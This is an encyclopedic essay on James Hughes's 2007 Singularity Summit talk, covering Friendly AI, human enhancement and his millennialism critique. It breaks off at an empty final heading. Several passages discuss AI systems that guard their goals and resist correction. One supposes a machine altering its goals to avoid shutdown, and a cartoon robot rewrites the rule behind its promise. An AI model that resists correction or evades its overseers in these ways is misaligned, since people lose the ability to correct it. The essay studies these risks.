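# James Hughes's "Waiting for the Great Leap...Forward?" (Singularity Summit, 2007)

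## The speaker, the Summit and the surviving record of the talk

*Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* is a talk that the American sociologist James Hughes gave in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a two-day conference in San Francisco about machines more intelligent than humans. Hughes agreed with his hosts that such machines were likely and could be very dangerous. The hosts put much of their hope in a technical project to design a safe machine, but Hughes wanted treaties, licences and new arrangements for work and income. He also suspected that some of the confidence at the Summit came more from religious habits of thought than from evidence.

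Hughes took his doctorate in sociology at the University of Chicago and has taught at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, according to the biography accompanying a later address, *KEYNOTE James Hughes*. In 2007 he was executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, and had written *Citizen Cyborg*, a book about how democracies should respond to technologies that redesign human beings. Transhumanists want to use technology to raise human abilities beyond their present limits. Hughes belonged to their left wing, which was first known as democratic transhumanism and later called itself technoprogressive. Technoprogressives want drugs, implants and other enhancements to be available to everyone, with governments regulating them for safety. IEET's mission statement, as reproduced by the podcast London Futurists, commits it to encouraging "responsible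 public policies for their safe and equitable use". Hughes told the Summit that he had spent the last couple of years trying to bring this group "in from the cold, from the futurist fringes" and into ordinary policy debate.

### The Singularity and the Singularity Institute

The word "Singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), his notes for a lecture seven months before the Summit, Vinge wrote that it was plausible that people would fairly soon create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way. He wrote that later events would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

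By 2007 the word "Singularity" covered several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute that ran the Summit, sorted them into three schools in a talk on the first morning, which Bailey (2007) summarised for the magazine *Reason* in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. Vinge's school holds that prediction fails once greater intelligence exists, much as an outside observer cannot see past the edge of a black hole. Accelerationists, the best known being the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extrapolate the exponential growth of information technology and expect it to bring the Singularity before 2050, with humans merging into their machines. The third idea, the intelligence explosion, goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can improve intelligence, each drives the other in a runaway process.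 Yudkowsky said that none of the three ideas implies another, though each lends the others some support.

Corwin (2007), who attended the Saturday session for IEET, had the impression that most speakers used "Singularity" as shorthand for the time when an artificial intelligence clearly overtakes humankind (*Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*). Hughes used the word about as loosely. For him and his audience, it meant the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to drive change that humans can't predict. He called people who expect the Singularity and want to bring it about safely "Singularitarians".

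Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and reason across most fields, as humans do. Nobody had one in 2007; engineers had only special-purpose systems. Tyler Emerson, the executive director of the host institute, listed some of these in the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s preview of the event, *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Abate, 2007): search engines, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and Stanley, a Volkswagen that had driven itself across the Mojave Desert two years earlier.

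Emerson's employer was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit in Palo Alto. Its central project was Friendly AI, the attempt to design a superintelligent machine whose goals are good for humans. The project made most sense to people who believed in the intelligence explosion. Another Summit speaker, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, gave part of the reasoning for it in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He argued that a self-improving machine would protect its original goals because, judged by those goals, a version of itself with different ones would act badly. If so, the builders have to get the goals right at the start. The institute continued after the conference series ended. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute after the 2012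 Summit and sold the Summit to Singularity University.

### How a regulator came to be on the programme

According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and SIAI founded the series in 2006 and held the first meeting at Stanford University. On 10 May 2006, shortly before the meeting, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, sent round an email, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), complaining that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. "The obvious choice to advocate this position would be James Hughes," he wrote, and he was puzzled that Hughes was not on the list.

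Hibbard went through the people who were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about threats to human survival and about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology, but had written nothing that Hibbard knew of about regulating AI. Kurzweil favoured rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but doubted that they could work for AI, because a greater intelligence would always get round a lesser one's measures. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the radical new technologies, which Hibbard thought both shameful and politically impossible. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky saw the dangers very clearly but was openly contemptuous of regulation. SIAI apparently meant to build the first AI itself and have it take over the world, in a friendly way, before governments could react. Hibbard thought that plan was unlikely to work. He wanted a public movement like those for environmental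 and consumer protection, and treaties on intelligent weapons modelled on those for nuclear, chemical and biological arms. This description of SIAI comes from an opponent, but it sets out the dispute that Hughes took up sixteen months later.

A correspondent advised Hibbard to submit questions to the organisers, and he sent them two messages. Whether the complaint influenced the next year's invitations is unknown. Hughes was among the seventeen confirmed speakers when Emerson (2007) announced the second Summit in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*.

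The Summit took place at the Palace of Fine Arts on Saturday 8 and Sunday 9 September 2007, under the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Thiel, a principal backer, was master of ceremonies. Emerson kept the ticket price to $50, including lunches, to draw a large crowd. Abate's preview gave an expected attendance of more than 700, Bailey reported about 600, and Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, gave a figure of about 1,000, along with more than 40 media outlets. Omohundro sat on SIAI's advisory board and had more reason than a visiting reporter to round up. Neither Bailey nor Omohundro explained where his number came from.

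The speakers did not form a choir. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, told the audience that AIs would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had searched the scientific literature for papers on AI containing the words "unlike previous" and could see no change in the claims of novelty since 1968. As *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007) reports, he concluded that no major discovery was at hand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that an AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as a Boeing 747 was to get built by accident in somebody's back yard. (Hughes, the next day, would warn of more or less that accident, at a lower level of intelligence.)

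The futurist Jamais Cascio, whose text IEET published, also brought up democracy, calling for an "Open Singularity". He said that talk of friendly AI would be meaningless if only "the few hundred of us in this room" decided what it meant. Cascio preferred open-source software, which would let millions of outsiders look for flaws. Hughes looked more to governments and international bodies, and he did not expect that to please everyone. After describing his background as bioethics, politics and public policy, he added, "Apparently some of you hate that, I've just heard."

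### What survives of the talk

SIAI released audio recordings first. On 1 October 2007 Omohundro linked to the audio of his own talk and promised edited video soon. By 29 October he had also linked to a video, and by July 2008 SIAI had posted videos of the Summit's sessions. IEET published the text of Hughes's talk on 2 November 2007, credited the transcription to the People's Database Project, and directed readers to SIAI's website for the audio. Omohundro thanked Drew Reynolds for a transcript of his own talk on a site called the "people-blog", so Reynolds may well have transcribed Hughes's talk too.

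Searches in late 2026 found no working video of Hughes's talk or of the closing panel, which he shared with Yudkowsky and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, though a copy of either may survive at an old link. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index that volunteers later used to divide up transcription work, has an entry for the talk but no clear entry for the panel. It lists the three panelists beside "A dialogue with Ray Kurzweil", apparently because the compiler combined two sessions.

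No transcript of the panel discussion is known, and this is the greater loss. Hughes spoke immediately before Yudkowsky, whose subject was "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and the panel was the natural place for the two to answer each other. Hughes also deferred points to the panel, including his suggestion that perhaps only governments should own machines above a certain level of intelligence, which he left "for discussion later".

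The transcript is a good enough record of the talk to work from. It lacks the slides, so readers have to reconstruct the jokes about Bender, the robot from the cartoon series *Futurama*, and its biographical note dates from after 2011. The transcript can be partly checked against Bailey's article, which also has Hughes discussing the Storm worm (malicious software then spreading across the internet), machine minds that might evolve from primitive ones, and government ownership on the model of nuclear weapons. But Bailey wrote that Storm had infected more than 50 million computers, while in the transcript Hughes speaks of up to two million machines and a peak of 56 million infected messages. The transcript is the safer source for figures, since Bailey may have mistaken messages for computers.

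Hughes almost certainly spoke on Sunday 9 September, although his introductory note on the IEET page gives the date as Saturday 8 September. Brooks gave the keynote on Saturday morning, as Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reported the same day, and Norvig opened the second day, according to Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*. In the index of videos, which appears to follow the running order, Hughes comes seven places after Norvig, counting a panel. David Orban's *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) broadly confirms that order for the first morning. Hughes's own remarks also fit a late slot, since he refers back to Peterson and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who both follow Norvig in the index, and mentions a treaty that he "didn't hear mentioned this weekend". No account from the time names the day outright,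 and speakers' memories are poor evidence here, since Omohundro dated his own talk to the 9th although the index places him on the first day.

### Abstract, title and order of argument

The abstract that IEET printed above the transcript differs substantially from the talk. In the abstract, Hughes predicts that sentient machine minds of greater than human ability are very likely within fifty years. On stage he gave no date and said of his belief in AGI, "I just believe it." The abstract's first safeguard is to design software that can recognise human sentience and perhaps feel empathy for it, but in the talk Hughes was much more doubtful about empathy between humans and machines. The term "social wage" appears only in the abstract, where it means an income for everyone out of the output of automated production. Hughes also says only there that machine minds able to obey the obligations of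 a democracy should own property and vote. In the talk he called more vaguely for renegotiating the contract around work and income, and said that robots should have rights "under certain specific conditions".

Conversely, the abstract contains no criticism of Singularitarians. Hughes's argument about their biases appears only in the talk, as does the suggestion that some technology might have to be banned. The abstract would have led readers to expect a list of policies, but not criticism of the Summit's hosts.

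Hughes never explains the title in either text. It echoes the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign to industrialise China rapidly, which ended in famine. It is even closer to "Waiting for the Great Leap Forwards", a 1988 song by the left-wing English singer Billy Bragg. Either allusion would suit Hughes's politics and his distrust of promises of sudden transformation, but no argument in the talk depends on them.

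Hughes opens the talk by stating his assumptions that AGI is likely, dangerous and probably alien to us, along with his doubts about Friendly AI. He then discusses the millennialist streak he sees in his audience. Next he considers software that might evolve uncontrolled on the internet, and the security services and international agreements that could contain it. Because policing such software might itself require powerful AI, he then makes the case for raising human intelligence and improving human morals. He goes on to discuss unemployment and income, then the rights of machine minds, and finally the licensing or banning of dangerous capacities. He closes by saying that he believes a good Singularity is possible.

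## Hughes's doubts about Friendly AI and his case for enhancing humans

Hughes shared his hosts' belief that AGI was likely and dangerous. He had thought it likely since he was about twelve and had no calculations to support this. He had one argument, which he admitted finding afterwards to rationalise the belief.

Hughes drew on sociology to argue that organisations already have a kind of greater-than-human intelligence. They have memory and intent, reflect on their own thinking, draw boundaries around themselves, and reproduce and divide. They may be no cleverer than a baby or a cockroach, but they show that intelligence can exist above the level of the individual. Google seemed to him another example, because it uses algorithms to process the knowledge of billions of people and returns the result to each of them. He suspected that people were wrong to expect AGI to appear as a designed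 mind in a box.

But an organisation's members do its thinking, and without them it has no intent and little memory. The analogy therefore supports the idea of intelligent networks that include humans, but it is little evidence on whether engineers can build a mind that doesn't.

The comparison with corporations is more useful on the question of danger, which is how two other speakers used it. Omohundro compared profit-maximising corporations to AIs whose only goal is acquisition, and mentioned a documentary that had diagnosed many of them as sociopaths. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, found the comparison somewhat reassuring. Bailey reports that Hall repeated the economist Robin Hanson's remark that we already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and are not all dead. Hall credited this partly to outside auditors. But a corporation also depends on staff who can refuse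 or resign, and it can't think much faster than they do, whereas a machine that ran without people would have neither limit.

Hughes thought a machine could be dangerous either by magnifying the malice or stupidity of the people who controlled it or by developing aims that conflicted with ours.

### The gecko

Hughes argued that we should expect a gap in empathy between ourselves and a machine, even one modelled on the brain, similar to the gap between him and his family's gecko. The family had owned the gecko for about ten years, and he had never felt that he was communicating with it. For all he knew, it thought he was a moving tree, even though by his figure they shared 60% of their DNA.

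Hughes also expected a machine's sense of time to differ from ours. The transcript has him saying that the machine will "even have our time sense", but his argument only makes sense with a "not". He recalled a *Star Trek* episode in which some people live so fast that the crew look like statues to them. Yudkowsky had said at the Summit that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Hughes wondered whether such a mind would even choose to talk to humans. He suggested it might start with the New York Stock Exchange or the bacteria in our gut.

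The gecko is weaker evidence than it seems, because geckos' small brains and lack of language can explain their silence without any appeal to evolutionary distance. Hughes also confused two questions, whether a machine can communicate with us and whether it wants anything like what we want. Programs trained on human writing now converse fluently, so he was too pessimistic about communication. The second question is still open. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, describes enormous differences in thinking and motivation between humans and AI, even AI trained to sound like us.

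Hughes presented the alienness of AI as the point where he and the Singularitarians began to diverge. This was unfair to Yudkowsky (2006), who wrote in a book chapter drafted a year before the Summit that two AI designs might have less in common than a human has with a petunia. He thought people assume otherwise because they evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, and they do the same with everything else. He cited an experiment in which Barrett and Keil told subjects stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp. The subjects kept picturing it in strongly human terms, although the stories described powers no human has.

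Friendly AI did not depend on a machine with human feelings either. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined it by outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, and said the term did not imply copying human instincts for friendship. The gecko example is a better argument against those at the Summit who hoped to rear an AI like a child, such as Sam Adams of IBM, whose Joshua Blue project aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old.

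Hughes still called Friendly AI a good project, but he thought it would mainly produce knowledge of how to make friendly human beings.

### The trolley and the footbridge

Another speaker, Wendell Wallach, had discussed programming ethical theories into computers. Hughes doubted that any single theory was safe to install, and illustrated this with two standard cases from moral psychology. In the first, a train is about to hit five children, and you can press a button to divert it onto a track where it will hit one person. In the second, you are standing on a bridge beside a very fat man whose body would stop the train if you pushed him off. Hughes said that 90% of people would press the button, but 90% would refuse to push the man.

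A utilitarian judges an act by the total good it does, so should treat the two cases alike. Hughes attributed the difference to a "monkey brain intuition" against shoving people onto railway tracks. He said he might want a perfect utilitarian as a soldier, but he wouldn't want to stand next to one on a bridge, and he didn't want a superintelligent one either. He was no keener on a strict deontologist, who follows duties whatever the consequences. His example was a person who never lies, whom he found merely annoying.

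His first figure is better supported than his second. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 people for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. On average across the countries, 81% would divert the trolley and 51% would push the man, so about half refuse to push. The participants were volunteers on a popular website, and about a third were young, college-educated men. The researchers also cite evidence that acceptance of the push has risen steadily over recent decades, so Hughes may have been closer to the truth in 2007. In all 42 countries, more people would divert the trolley than push the man.

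The survey also partly tests his explanation. Unlike pressing the button, pushing the man requires physical force and uses his death to save the others. Awad and colleagues included a case in which the diverted trolley hits a worker whose body stops it, so his death saves the five but nobody touches him. In that case, 72% of respondents accepted the diversion, nine points fewer than accepted the ordinary diversion and 21 more than accepted the push. This suggests, as Hughes supposed, that physical force affects people's judgments more than using a death as a means does, though people disagree about whether the worker's death is intended.

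Hughes then cited brain-damaged patients who say without hesitation that they would push, and called them "perfect utilitarian thinkers". The research, published in 2007, was on people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Such damage dulls emotional responses. *The role of social cognition in decision making* recounts that these patients did choose to push. But they had also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, whereas a perfect utilitarian would be unlikely to give up money out of resentment.

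A later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, narrows the finding further. Such patients usually answer moral dilemmas normally, except when they would personally have to cause someone serious bodily harm. They also tend to ignore intentions when they judge accidents and failed attempts to cause harm. These are all answers to imaginary cases, so nobody knows what the patients would do in real ones. Hughes's conclusion doesn't depend on this evidence, however, because a programmer could write software that applied one moral theory in every case, and most of us would find some of the results horrible.

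The Singularity Institute was not proposing to do this, which is a problem for Hughes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) ridiculed people who proposed four great moral principles for an AI without asking what would happen if the principles were wrong. He pointed out that human psychology has hundreds of drives. If programmers managed to transfer rough versions of ten, the machine would completely disregard the others and might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He made a related point at the Summit by asking what values the ancient Greeks would have given their AIs. Those machines would presumably have blocked the abolition of slavery.

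His own proposal was to have the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't get him what he wants. The AI would reason the same way about everyone and act only where the resulting wishes largely agreed. It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and if the answer became too uncertain, it would call a programmer or shut itself down.

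Yudkowsky conceded that the remaining problems might prove impossible or ill-defined. He also conceded that programmers would have to choose the starting definition and that their choice could influence everything afterwards. Hughes would have done better to press him on that choice. Someone has to decide how to extrapolate other people's wishes, and the 2004 plan leaves this to a handful of programmers trying, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "not to be jerks".

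### Editing the entry for "Honor"

Hughes also worried that motives drift. He showed a cartoon of a robot welcoming human guests to its annual "Meat and Greet". The robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill anyone that day, excuses itself to check on the potatoes, and goes off to edit the entry. Hughes thought that people were already beginning to edit their moral intuitions in a similar way, and mentioned research suggesting that liberals can ignore intuitions about purity and hierarchy that many conservatives have. He concluded that computers would be able to edit theirs as well.

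Perhaps they would be able to edit their motives, but Omohundro argued that they would not want to, because a machine judges any new goals by its present ones and so refuses them. Omohundro (2007), in *Foresight Vision Talk*, compared this to someone wondering whether to try crack. The person decides by the values he has today, even though he might be blissful by his own standards once addicted. In his Summit talk, Omohundro expected such a system to copy its utility function, the formula it uses to rank outcomes, and store the copies securely.

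The cartoon fits Omohundro's account rather better than Hughes's. The robot means to kill its guests both before and after the edit, which changes only the text behind its promise. An agent that guards its own goals has a strong reason to rewrite a rule that gets in their way, so builders could face this failure even if the agent's goals never drift.

Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that already has consistent goals. He knew that the neural networks and evolutionary programs of the day didn't fit that description, but he expected self-improvement to make their goals more consistent. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles wasting petrol, and a system able to redesign itself has a reason to remove faults like that. Until it does, its goals may well shift, and we can't tell from the argument which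 ones will remain afterwards. Omohundro also allowed for obscure exceptions in which a utility function refers to itself. Another exception might arise if people could inspect a machine's goals and would switch it off for having the wrong ones. The machine might then serve its present goals best by changing them.

Hall's view was closer to Hughes's. Asimov's robots had fixed laws in their circuits and did not improve themselves. Hall hoped that real AIs would, according to Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007), a blog post from the same day. He compared writing fixed laws for them to asking Hammurabi to foresee the Enron scandal. He wanted something more like a conscience, which people already know how to instil by raising children. Bailey adds that a very clever AI with access to its own source code could change fixed rules anyway, but this may be Bailey's own gloss, since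 the blog post doesn't include it. The point invites the same reply as Hughes's cartoon, and it also applies to a conscience, which is no harder to edit than a rule.

The disagreement matters because someone has to keep watching a machine whose goals drift for as long as it runs, while the first mistake may be permanent in a machine that protects its goals and resists correction. Yudkowsky had described the second problem in 2004. He wrote that a self-modifying AI with a constant utility function would not let anyone tamper with that function, so he wanted a design that stayed correctable however often it rewrote itself. He hoped extrapolated volition would provide one, since the machine would step aside if people's extrapolated wishes were against it.

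### Whether a maker may put humans first

Hughes had a moral objection as well as practical ones. He asked whether we want to treat other minds by shackling them, as designers would if they made a sentient machine always care about human interests before its own. He immediately saw that if machine and human minds deserve the same treatment, and we may correct the machines' values, then perhaps we should also send every racist for compulsory re-education. He did not resolve this problem, but recommended an essay by Nick Bostrom.

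*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom, 2001) lists seven principles. Under two of them, a mind's moral status does not depend on whether it runs on silicon or tissue, or on whether it was designed or born. Others concern the duties of makers, who should generally not create a person whose life will not be worth living, must make fair provision for those they do create, and share responsibility for what their creations do. When choosing between possible beings, makers have some reason to create the one with the best life ahead of it.

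Hughes told the audience that Bostrom wants makers to commit to "a flourishing mind" and would not let them build one that can reach an IQ of 120 but no higher. Bostrom's essay has no such example. Its closest principle is the one about the best life, which Bostrom states as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Against this, he also holds that the interests of existing persons should guide the creation of new ones, and that nobody should create beings likely to harm those interests. Once a being exists, its own interests count too. Bostrom therefore gives designers more room to put humans first than Hughes suggested, at least before the machine exists. Hughes partly accepted this when he said that an IQ of 120 million was perhaps not all right.

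The word "shackle" also implies that the machine has a self with interests, which its designers then suppress. *Creating Friendly AI* has a section titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", and a machine without our evolutionary history might have no selfishness to suppress. Hughes could not easily dismiss this, because he had just argued that machine minds would be alien. If they are as strange as he thought, we can't assume that putting humans first would feel like servitude to them, or that it wouldn't.

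The abstract's condition for giving machine minds property and votes is that they can meet the obligations of a democracy. This tests their ability but doesn't separately require that they can feel anything, although the abstract elsewhere distinguishes "self-willed" from "zombie" machine intelligence. Hughes also didn't deal with copying. Two months after the Summit, Omohundro listed among the dangers of the new technologies that everybody might make a million copies of themselves. If each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers would control elections.

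Shulman and Bostrom later took up a version of this problem in *Sharing the world with digital minds* (2021). They consider machine minds that could have much stronger claims to resources and influence than any human, for instance because mass-produced minds might gain enormous benefits from small amounts of resources. If machines deserve rights, equal treatment might leave humans with very little, and Hughes's democratic formula does not resolve this.

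### Better humans

Hughes's alternative was to raise human intelligence along with that of machines. He took the idea from Vinge, who had presented intelligence amplification (IA) alongside AI. Hughes hoped people would use drugs, implants or computer links to stay one step ahead of the change. He said that we know roughly how humans think, and that some of them are already friendly. He also wanted to keep human brains involved in controlling whatever systems people built. He was content that engineers had made useful, unconscious tools and no progress on AGI, since people don't want appliances that argue with them.

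Singularitarians had a moral reply and a practical one. The moral reply was that "the code is pure", because evolution made people selfish, whereas a programmer starts clean. In support of this, Hughes quoted Vinge, who had written that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Hughes answered that we might purify humans too. Scientists were already finding the roots of sociopathy, violence and lack of empathy, and he saw great promise in improving people's moral abilities, the subject of his next book.

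Hughes's own evidence should have made him more cautious. The patients who were given the footbridge dilemma had lost some of their emotional response, which made them calmer about killing one person to save five but angrier about a bad offer of money, so morality doesn't seem to be a single trait that can be turned up or down. The worry about thought police applies at least as strongly to humans as to machines. Consent would remove much of that worry for adults, but Hughes looked forward to parents controlling their children's minds, and joked that he was almost too late with his own, who were twelve and fourteen.

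The practical reply to enhancing humans was that AIs would improve too quickly. Hughes imitated people making this argument, saying the AIs would "bootstrap themselves into godhood in 3.5 seconds" and turn the planet into computronium, matter arranged to do nothing but compute. "Well, okay, maybe," he said, and added that in that case people had to talk about preventing it. This is a large concession, because if machines can improve that fast, enhanced humans won't keep up and everything depends on prevention.

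Yudkowsky's actual argument did not depend on such speed. He had considered human enhancement at the start of his career but chose AI, mainly because he did not expect enhancement beyond the human range to arrive in time. He thought upgrading a brain was like inflating a bird to the size of a 747, when building the aircraft would be easier. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and quite small chemical changes can drive people mad. He was not certain of any of this and said he would be pleased to be wrong. But he thought waiting for smarter humans would be fatal if AI came first.

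Yudkowsky has since moved part of the way towards Hughes. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the supplement to his book with Soares, answers "No". In it, they argue that enhanced humans would fare no better against superintelligence than cyborg horses built in 1908 would have fared against the Model T Ford, and that screens can already feed information to the brain. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares now want humanity to pursue enhancement. They say that humans come "pre-aligned" and that researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might be able to design a safe superintelligence, given years or decades.

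They say governments must first stop the race to build superintelligence. They also admit that a group of enhanced geniuses might try to seize power, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them inside a well-designed institution. Hughes had said in 2007 that superintelligent humans would need to be friendly and accountable too. But he was wrong about the competition with machine minds. The abstract presents enhancement as a way to give people a chance against them, in the economy and even in a conflict, which on present evidence is its least plausible use.

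## The charge that Singularity thinking carries a millennialist bias

Hughes wanted people to discuss how to prevent a runaway AI, and in the talk he gave millennialism as a reason Singularitarians neglected the subject. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, with a redeemer to cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. He found it among medieval French peasants, Chinese rebels who followed a supposed Buddha, fascists, and revolutionary socialists.

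Like the Summit audience, Hughes expected the Singularity, but he complained that utopian and apocalyptic impulses bias people's judgment. He did not want anyone to give up hope or dread. He said his own utopian side made him want a better world, and his apocalyptic side made him work for things like arms control.

Hughes described two biases. The first is to assume that whatever comes of the Singularity will be good. He said Singularitarians admit under pressure that it could be catastrophic but still insist on going full speed ahead. The second is to trust a few programmers to remove the danger by making the AI Friendly, so that it comes out of its box "just like Jesus Christ, descending with a host of angels". Hughes called this magical thinking and pictured the saviours as "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab.

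The position Hughes mocked is not always inconsistent. Someone can take the danger seriously and still want to hurry, for instance because a less careful group might otherwise build the machine first. That judgment about the odds may be a bad one, but it doesn't require millennialist faith.

### The test of atomic war

Hughes repeated a question that Singularitarians had asked in reply: is it apocalyptic to worry about atomic war, which is a real possibility? He said it wasn't, but he thought something had gone wrong in the mind of a person who is always certain that atomic war will happen. He thought a person whose worry leads them to work for arms control, diplomacy and international policing is engaging seriously with the problem.

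The test combines how sure people are with what they do about it, but one doesn't determine the other. A diplomat might privately be certain of war and still negotiate. Hughes also drew too sharp a line between politics and laboratories. Engineers made unauthorised use of nuclear warheads harder by fitting them with coded locks, and nobody would call that magic. A small technical project should be called magic only if people expect it to make everything else unnecessary.

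Peter Thiel, who spoke on the Sunday morning, said the Singularity would either bring "the biggest boom ever" or probably "blow up the whole world", according to *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007). He concluded that investors could only sensibly bet on success. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) recounts his joke that people who predict the end of the world won't make much money even if they are right. This reasoning is sound for an investor, but it holds however likely the apocalypse is, so a government that followed it would spend nothing on preventing one. Thiel planned for a good outcome without assuming it would happen. He did fund some prevention as a backer of the Singularity Institute, though it was the kind Hughes distrusted.

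Yudkowsky fits the caricature of the programmers better, since his 2004 plan left the crucial choices to a handful of programmers. Yet he had conceded that the remaining problems might prove impossible, which suggests he was not certain of salvation. Yudkowsky did badly on the other half of the test if Hibbard was right about his contempt for regulation. Jamais Cascio passes fairly easily, because his worry led him to propose opening the work to outsiders.

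### Four ways to go wrong

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Hughes borrowed three categories from the study of Christianity. The categories differ in what they leave for people to do.

Premillennialists expect everything to get awful before Christ returns. They believe they can't influence the timing and can only save souls in the meantime. Hughes saw a secular version of this in Marxists who expect capitalism to ruin everyone and produce the revolution by itself. Postmillennialists think people must build the kingdom before Christ returns, a belief that inspired Christian campaigns against slavery and alcohol. The secular counterpart is Leninism, which holds that a vanguard must lead the workers to utopia. Amillennialists believe that the perfect age has already begun through some institution, as the Catholic Church taught about itself and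 some foreign communists believed about Stalin's Russia.

He added messianic movements, which depend on a particular leader or group, and millenarian ones, which expect revolutionary violence to help bring in the new age.

He then listed four errors. Utopian optimism and apocalyptic pessimism are mistakes about the outcome, while fatalism and messianism are mistakes about human action. The fatalist thinks nothing people do will matter, and the messianist thinks one person, group or project has a unique role in saving everybody. The errors don't match the categories exactly. Fatalism clearly belongs to premillennialists, but optimism is common to nearly all millennialists, since even the Norse Ragnarök ends with a new earth. Hughes assigned no special error to postmillennialists or amillennialists, though complacency would suit the latter.

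Postmillennialists are a problem for Hughes's argument because they believe in the kind of collective effort he recommends. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, a reference article, suggests that optimistic hopes for AI could count as postmillennialism, since humans create the golden age themselves. If so, hopeful engineers share a postmillennialist outlook with the abolitionists, and the label alone is not a criticism.

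Hughes's main examples in computing were Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil insisted that technological progress had continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes saw damnation for late adopters in Moravec's claim that an entity that failed to keep up with its neighbours was likely to be eaten, and that this might be routine for humans who stayed too long on Earth.

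Hughes argued that all four errors make people undervalue politics. These people may also come to divide the world into friends and enemies of the cause, and to hate those with a slightly different version of it more than outright opponents. Some become willing to accept authoritarian leaders or violence to get quick results.

But Hughes thought apocalyptic fear could also be useful. In the late 1990s, people worried that old software that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing their systems, the date passed without major failures, and many analysts credited the repairs. Hughes admitted that the money may not have been well spent, but he thought fear had helped get the work done. He was less happy with the American response to bioterrorism, which had arguably drawn attention away from more likely dangers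 such as pandemic flu.

Hughes's chapter also includes exceptions that make it less useful for diagnosing bias. Dread was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis, some individuals do have a unique role in history, and nobody could do anything about a nearby gamma-ray burst. We can call a response excessive only if we already know roughly how large the danger is, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

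### A quarrel among transhumanists

In 2012 Hughes applied the argument to the Singularity Institute by name. He called the institute the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism and described its attempt to build a protective machine god as magical thinking. He wrote that he had already made this diagnosis in the 2008 chapter, but the chapter mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the institute.

He also tried to explain why so many Singularitarians were libertarians. He argued that if the technology is coming whatever anyone does, people don't need collective action to get it. If governments are also too slow and stupid to avert its dangers, the only people who matter are the few computer scientists who might write the first superintelligence's "friendliness code". This plausibly explains why the two beliefs are compatible, but Hughes offered no evidence that belief in inevitability makes people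 libertarian. His chapter also contains a counterexample. Orthodox Marxists thought their victory was inevitable too, but drew very different conclusions about the state.

Hughes had a personal stake in this debate. He had founded IEET with Bostrom in 2005 and had been a director of the World Transhumanist Association. By his account, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board and pushed out the left. He wrote that, with Thiel's money, they had since come to dominate the transhumanist movement. He was therefore analysing the psychology of people who had defeated him. This doesn't make him wrong, but a Singularitarian could reasonably want someone less involved to assess the charge.

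Hughes ended by hoping for an egalitarian millennialism rather than abolishing it altogether. It would promise everyone anti-ageing treatment, a basic income and a shorter working week under a world government.

### What Singularitarians can say in reply

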